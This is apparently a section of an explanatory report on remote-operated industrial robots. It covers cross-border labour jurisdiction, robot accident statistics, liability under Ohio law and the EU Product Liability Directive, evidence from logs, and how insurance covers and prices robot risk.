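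Training rules can reach further, because some of them apply to the use of the machine rather than to the driver's contract. The Dutch employer has to protect its own staff from the equipment in its warehouse, so it can't ignore the competence of whoever controls that equipment. American law has a similar effect. The Occupational Safety and Health Act covers work performed in workplaces in the United States, so it applies to the warehouse in Ohio but not to a desk in Manila. OSHA can cite an employer whose staff are exposed to a hazard that another company created. It is less certain whether the employer in Ohio must also evaluate the foreign driver under the forklift rule, or could only be cited for exposing its staff to an untrained driver.

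When an operator in Manila steers a shelf robot in a Tokyo shop, Philippine law protects the operator and Japanese law protects the shop staff who walk past the robot. A Japanese labour inspector can visit the shop, examine the robot and order changes there, but has no authority to enter the Manila office or question its staff about how long they had been awake. After an accident, the inspector would depend on the companies' records or on help from Philippine authorities.

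Companies can fill part of the gap by contract. A warehouse could require remote operators to have the same training as its own drivers, set maximum hours and rest periods, keep the command logs on its own servers, and reserve the right to inspect the control room. It could also block the login of any operator who has been on duty too long. Such terms work only if the warehouse checks that they are followed, and its staff usually cannot enforce a contract they did not sign. An authority that wants a quicker remedy can prohibit using the robot on site until the company shows who is controlling it and under what conditions.

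## Accidents, liability and insurance

At least 41 people died in robot-related accidents at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, identified these deaths by searching official accident descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". Fixed robots accounted for 34 of the deaths and mobile ones for seven. In 32 cases, the description mentions contact with a robot moving under its own power.

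Someone was maintaining the robot in at least 24 of the 41 cases. Layne could identify the type of maintenance in 17 of them, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. On-site staff still do these jobs when robots are supervised remotely.

The total depends heavily on what counts as a robot. Layne works for NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* gives an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, although that count covered two fewer years.

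### Injuries that people survived

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents among the severe injuries that employers reported to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of them, mostly amputating fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. According to Electrical Contractor's *OSHA Releases Seven Year Lookback on Workplace Accidents*, employers sent federal OSHA 70,206 severe injury reports of all kinds from 2015 to 2021. Robots therefore accounted for roughly one in 1,000 reports.

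The newest and largest American study, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), also covers milder injuries. It identified 1,076 claims, about 85% of which involved only medical treatment or at most a week off work. Claims fell by 51% over the period, and the study suggests that better safety standards may have helped. But it lacked the reliable employee numbers needed to calculate injury rates, and it omits most very large employers because they insure themselves.

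Mobile robots were involved in 6% of the Ohio claims and 30% of the severe accidents reported to OSHA. The OSHA reports are more recent on average, so the difference may partly reflect the spread of mobile robots. Only four Ohio claims came from transport, warehousing and utilities, too few to judge how safe warehouse robots are.

Data from other countries also mostly concern factories. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 injuries in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Findings from Japan and Sweden, which Layne cites through OSHA, also link many robot injuries to maintenance, testing and programming.

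### Restarts and failed supervision

In three fatal accidents that Layne describes, a machine moved unexpectedly. Someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck a worker. An injection-moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of its robot looking for tools. A laser-guided forklift started moving again and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. A remote operator who pressed "resume" at the wrong moment could cause the same kind of accident.

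The first recorded death caused by a robot in the United States was in 1979, when a robot arm struck and killed a worker at a car plant. The robot kept running, and nobody found him for 30 minutes. A remote operator who responded only to alerts from the robot would not have known about the accident either, because the robot had not stopped.

None of these accounts mentions a remote operator, and the statistics would not reliably show one. Layne recorded whether a robot was moving under its own power but not who gave the command. Suresh and colleagues included "remotely guide" and "remotely piloted" among their search terms but did not report the claims found with those terms separately. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* adds that US injury data have no standard code for robots and little detail on how accidents happened. The figures therefore cannot show whether remote operators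 prevent more injuries than they cause.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the woman employed to supervise it from the driver's seat was looking at a phone. US investigators blamed her inattention and criticised the company's safety culture. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. Although she was in the car, a remote operator who stops watching could face similar accusations.

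### Who pays for a broken leg

In a hypothetical accident, a driverless forklift in an Ohio warehouse stops because a strip of plastic is hanging in front of its scanner. An employee of the logistics firm that runs the warehouse crouches down to remove it. A remote operator at another company, whose video feed froze three seconds earlier, sees an empty aisle and presses "resume". The scanner should still keep the forklift from moving, but a faulty software update has shortened the scanner's range, and the forklift hits the employee and breaks the employee's leg.

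The employer's workers' compensation insurance pays first, covering treatment and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, the worker generally cannot sue the employer. Ohio makes an exception for intentional harm and presumes intent if an employer deliberately removed a safety guard. If a manager switched off the scanner to avoid needless stops, the employer might lose its protection from lawsuits, though a court would have to decide whether a scanner counts as a guard.

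To recover other losses, such as compensation for pain, the worker has to sue someone else. A negligence claim requires showing that the defendant owed the worker reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby caused the injury. The remote-operation company is normally liable for its employees' mistakes at work. It may also be liable for its own carelessness, such as giving one operator too many trucks. The worker could sue the operator personally, but the operator probably has little money, and enforcing an American judgment in Manila would be slow. The site owner is a likely defendant only if it controlled something that contributed to the accident, such as the network or the lighting.

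If the logistics firm closely directed the operator's work, a court might treat the operator as its temporary employee, which could block the negligence claim as well. Temporary staffing is already common in factories. Of the 158 Ohio claims from the service sector, 114 came from temporary staffing agencies, and 98 of those involved people working in manufacturing. OSHA and NIOSH advise staffing agencies and host companies to define their safety responsibilities in the contract.

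A claim against the robot maker or software supplier can rest on a manufacturing defect, a dangerous design or inadequate warnings. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* says inadequate warnings may be the easiest of these grounds to use against makers of home robots, and gives the example of 1X's humanoid NEO, which relies on a remote teleoperator for an estimated 30 to 40% of its operation. In the forklift case, the worker could argue that the maker should have warned that a frozen picture can look live.

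Suppose the worker's losses come to $600,000, and a jury assigns 40% of the fault to the robot maker, 35% to the remote-operation company and 25% to the employer. In Ohio, a defendant with no more than half the fault generally pays only its own share. The two companies would together pay $450,000, and the worker could not sue the employer for the remaining $150,000. Workers' compensation covers some of that loss, but its insurer may reclaim part of its payment from the damages.

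### The same accident in Rotterdam

In the EU, an injured worker could claim full compensation from the robot maker. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, requires proof of a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not of negligence. If another party's mistake contributed, the maker still owes the full amount and must try to recover part of it from that party. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the amount.

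Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products placed on the market that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. A forklift placed on the market a week before the cutoff stays under the 1985 directive, even if it is involved in an accident in 2030.

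Software now explicitly counts as a product. A maker can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but it loses this defence if the cause was an update under its control or the lack of an update needed for safety. The maker would therefore be liable for the faulty scanner update. A software supplier whose component caused the defect is also liable. The worker can claim the full amount from either, and no contract can limit that right.

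A customer who substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control and puts it into service takes on the maker's liability. A new ten-year period for claims can also begin. Retraining a robot could therefore make a warehouse liable as a manufacturer if the retraining counts as a substantial modification under machinery law.

It is less clear whether the directive covers the remote-operation company. Providers of a "related service", a digital service that the product needs for at least one of its functions, can be liable. The video system and the software behind the resume button probably qualify, but it is debatable whether the operator's decision is part of the digital service. If it isn't, the worker would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim over the operator's mistake.

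Blaming the operator may not help the maker much. The Machinery Regulation requires an autonomous forklift to keep performing its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. If the forklift breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court presumes that it is defective unless the maker proves otherwise. A forklift could be defective simply because it lets one careless click injure someone.

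The directive excludes damage to the defective truck itself and to property used only for professional purposes, so the warehouse would need another legal basis to claim for its racks. It lets insurers that have paid for an injury take over the worker's claim, so Germany's statutory accident insurers, for example, can try to recover their costs from the robot maker.

### What a log can prove

Liability could depend on the timestamps in the logs. Suppose a truck hits a worker after a remote operator tells it to resume. The video server recorded its last picture at 14:02:33, and the truck recorded the "resume" command at 14:02:36. The operator can argue that the picture was out of date and blame the supplier of the video system, which gave no warning that the image had frozen. But if the server's clock was four seconds slow, the last picture actually arrived at 14:02:37. The video was then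 still running when the operator pressed the button, and the operator may have failed to see the worker.

If older entries showed that operators had stopped trucks 40 times that year because staff were crouching beside them, the worker could use them to show that the company knew about the danger. If the company had responded by slowing the trucks, the same entries would help its defence. A record that the customer had ignored repeated scanner warnings might help the robot maker in Ohio, where fault is divided. In the EU, it would mainly help the maker recover money from the customer afterwards.

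Under the new directive, a worker who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and take trade secrets into account. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes the product is defective. Defendants can also ask for evidence from the worker.

A company only has to disclose evidence it has, which could tempt some to record less, but that would be risky. A court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the worker shows that the defect or link is likely. A company without logs would have little evidence to rebut that presumption. In the US, courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

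Some companies want to build insurance into the logging system. Computer Weekly's *QuikBot and EFGH bring real-time insurance to physical AI* describes a plan for delivery robots that would insure each recorded action. QuikBot's chief executive says this could cut claims handling from days to minutes, because both sides would use the same data. However, QuikBot also runs the robots, so an injured pedestrian might reasonably want an independent copy of the record.

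### Which insurance policy responds

A remote-operation company can hold several insurance policies and still not be covered for an accident. Actuarial Post's *Insuring Physical AI* lists most of the policy types in the table below and warns of overlaps and gaps between them. Policy wordings vary, so the last column shows only common limits.

| Policy | Who would hold it | What it could pay for | Common limit |
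|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | Logistics firm | The worker's treatment and part of the lost wages | Covers only the firm's own employees |
| General liability | Site owner, remote-operation company | Injury to outsiders and damage to their property | May exclude professional services or AI |
| Product liability | Robot maker, software supplier | Injury caused by a defective truck or update | May exclude mistakes in a service |
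| Professional liability | Remote-operation company, software supplier | Financial loss caused by a mistake in a service | Often excludes bodily injury |
| Cyber | Any of these companies | Restoring systems and lost income after an attack | Often excludes bodily injury |

In Britain, an injured employee can sue the employer for negligence, and most employers must carry at least £5 million of liability insurance for such claims.

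If a remote operator's click causes an accident that breaks someone's leg, insurance might not cover the injury. The general liability insurer might exclude the click as a professional service, while the professional liability insurer might refuse to pay for bodily injury. Coverage could also fail if an intruder took over the truck through the network, because the cyber policy may exclude injuries and the general policy may exclude cyberattacks.

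In Insurance Business' *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves*, Andrew Hill of the insurance broker WTW advises brokers to start with triggers and exclusions. A trigger is the event that determines which year's policy applies. A supplier might release a faulty update in 2026 that causes an accident in 2027 and leads to a claim in 2028. Some policies cover accidents that happen while the policy is in force and others cover claims that arrive in that time, so a supplier that changes insurers could be left without cover.

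Insurance exclusions for AI are becoming more common. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing their cover separately in each type of policy, sometimes by changing a definition instead of adding an obvious exclusion. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, including one that covers bodily injury. These could affect a robot that uses a language model to interpret orders. It is debatable whether a learned control policy that only produces movements counts as generative AI.

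### What insurers ask for

Most robot insurance contracts are private, so the public knows little about their conditions. *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, an application form for this kind of insurance, asks a senior member of staff to disclose everything relevant. According to the form, the answers affect whether the insurer offers cover, the amount of cover and its price.

What a company tells its insurer can limit how it runs its robots. If it declares 10 trucks per operator and later assigns 15 without telling the insurer, the insurer may dispute a claim. In Britain, however, an insurer generally cannot rely on a broken condition if the customer shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred.

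The Romanian insurer Asirom reviewed the technical features and intended uses of a humanoid and a four-legged robot before insuring them, according to Digi24's *Un robot umanoid și un „câine-robot” au fost asigurați pentru prima dată*. Neither the premium nor the covered risks are public. In Japan, Tokio Marine discusses cover for delivery robots case by case, according to its 2023 presentation on their risk assessment and insurance.

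Tokio Marine announced a broader policy for wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots in October 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* reports that premiums depend on the robot's use and surroundings and will be about 20% higher than those for conventional industrial equipment. The policy covers repairs, injuries to third parties, and the wages of workers who fill in for a broken robot.

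Chinese insurers began selling specialised robot policies in September 2025, according to *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market* (An, 2025). The state-owned insurer PICC offers one that covers both damage to the robot and third-party liability. The Hangzhou municipal government's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025) lists collisions, falls, electrical failures and cyberattacks among the causes of damage covered. Another insurer, CPIC, sells cover for rented humanoids by the day, week or month.

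PICC also insures robots on the rental platform Sharebot. PYMNTS reports that by April 2026 more than 1,000 of them were insured for a total of over 200 million yuan, or roughly $28,000 per robot. That may be enough to replace a cheap humanoid, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of a serious injury in the United States. The injuries of the six Ohio workers who could never work again cost an average of $678,000 each.

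None of these reports mentions a certified scanner, a log or a maximum number of robots per operator as a condition. Insurers may still require them in individual contracts.

Customers who hire robots as a service need to check whether the contract limits the supplier's liability. For example, the limit might be 12 monthly fees of $5,000. If the customer has to pay a $678,000 injury claim and the limit applies, it can recover only $60,000 from the supplier. Under the new EU directive, the limit would not bind the injured worker, but it may still apply between the two companies. The directive allows a robot maker to waive its right to recover money from a small software supplier.

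### How uncertainty raises the price

Insurers base a premium on the expected loss:

expected annual loss = accidents per year × average cost per accident

The cost of accidents is hard to estimate because a few claims are extremely expensive. The median workers' compensation claim in Ohio cost $532, while the average was $7,718. Six claims for permanent total disability made up 49% of all costs, so three more of similar size would have raised the total by about a quarter. These figures are not adjusted for inflation and cover only workers' compensation, so a lawsuit today could cost much more.

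Take ten driverless forklifts that each run 4,000 hours a year, and assume that a serious injury costs $700,000.

| Rate of serious injuries | Expected number per year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million hours | 0.004 | $2,800 |
| One in 1 million hours | 0.04 | $28,000 |
| One in 100,000 hours | 0.4 | $280,000 |

If the insurer knew that the middle rate was right, the expected loss would be $28,000. If it instead gives the middle rate a 50% chance and each of the others 25%, the expected loss is $84,700, about three times as much, because the high rate would add far more to the expected loss than the low rate would subtract. The premium also has to cover the insurer's expenses and profit.

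The high rate becomes less likely as robots run longer without a serious injury. By the same calculation, the expected loss is $49,400 after 100,000 hours without one and $23,200 after 300,000. Ten forklifts take seven and a half years to run 300,000 hours, while a maker with 1,000 identical trucks in use reaches that total in less than a month. A small company with unusual robots will therefore probably pay more for insurance per truck. Frequent retraining can also keep the price high, because hours run before retraining then count for less.

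### Does insurance limit autonomy?

The clearest requirements come from compulsory insurance laws. PYMNTS reports that 38 US states have rules on liability coverage for autonomous vehicles. California requires manufacturers to have $5 million in insurance or another financial guarantee before they test or operate these vehicles on public roads, and Alabama requires $2 million for automated commercial trucks with no driver on board. Such rules could apply to a yard truck that crosses a public street, but would not apply to a forklift that stays in a warehouse.

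Insurers' own terms provide weaker evidence. Tokio Marine's 20% surcharge would add only $1,000 to a $5,000 premium. PICC has dropped one possible restriction by insuring Sharebot's robots without a fixed operating address. In the United States, Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about half as much per mile while the car's driving software is on, but a person still has to supervise the car, so the discount does not show what Lemonade would charge without one.

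Most claims that insurance decides whether companies can use robots come from people who sell robots or insurance. The founder of Deyi Robotics told An that customers in Europe and Australia insist on insurance before using its machines. The Hangzhou article argues that insurance increases robot use because small companies hesitate to risk such expensive equipment. Both claims are plausible, but neither shows that insurers require a remote operator or limit what a robot may do alone.

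Better evidence would be two insurance quotes for the same fleet, one with a remote operator and one without. The forklift example gives an idea of how large the difference would have to be to cover the operators' wages. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 4.2 people, who would together earn roughly $16,000 a year at the top of the reported Manila pay range. A 19% reduction in the $84,700 expected loss would cover that. At $40,000 a year per person, the wages would be $168,000, about twice the expected loss.

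An insurance discount could help pay for an operator in Manila, but it could not cover the full cost of one in Ohio. The insurer would also need evidence that the operator prevents about a fifth of expected losses, and the accident records cannot provide it. A discount for using a certified scanner is easier to justify, because engineers can at least calculate how often its hardware will fail.
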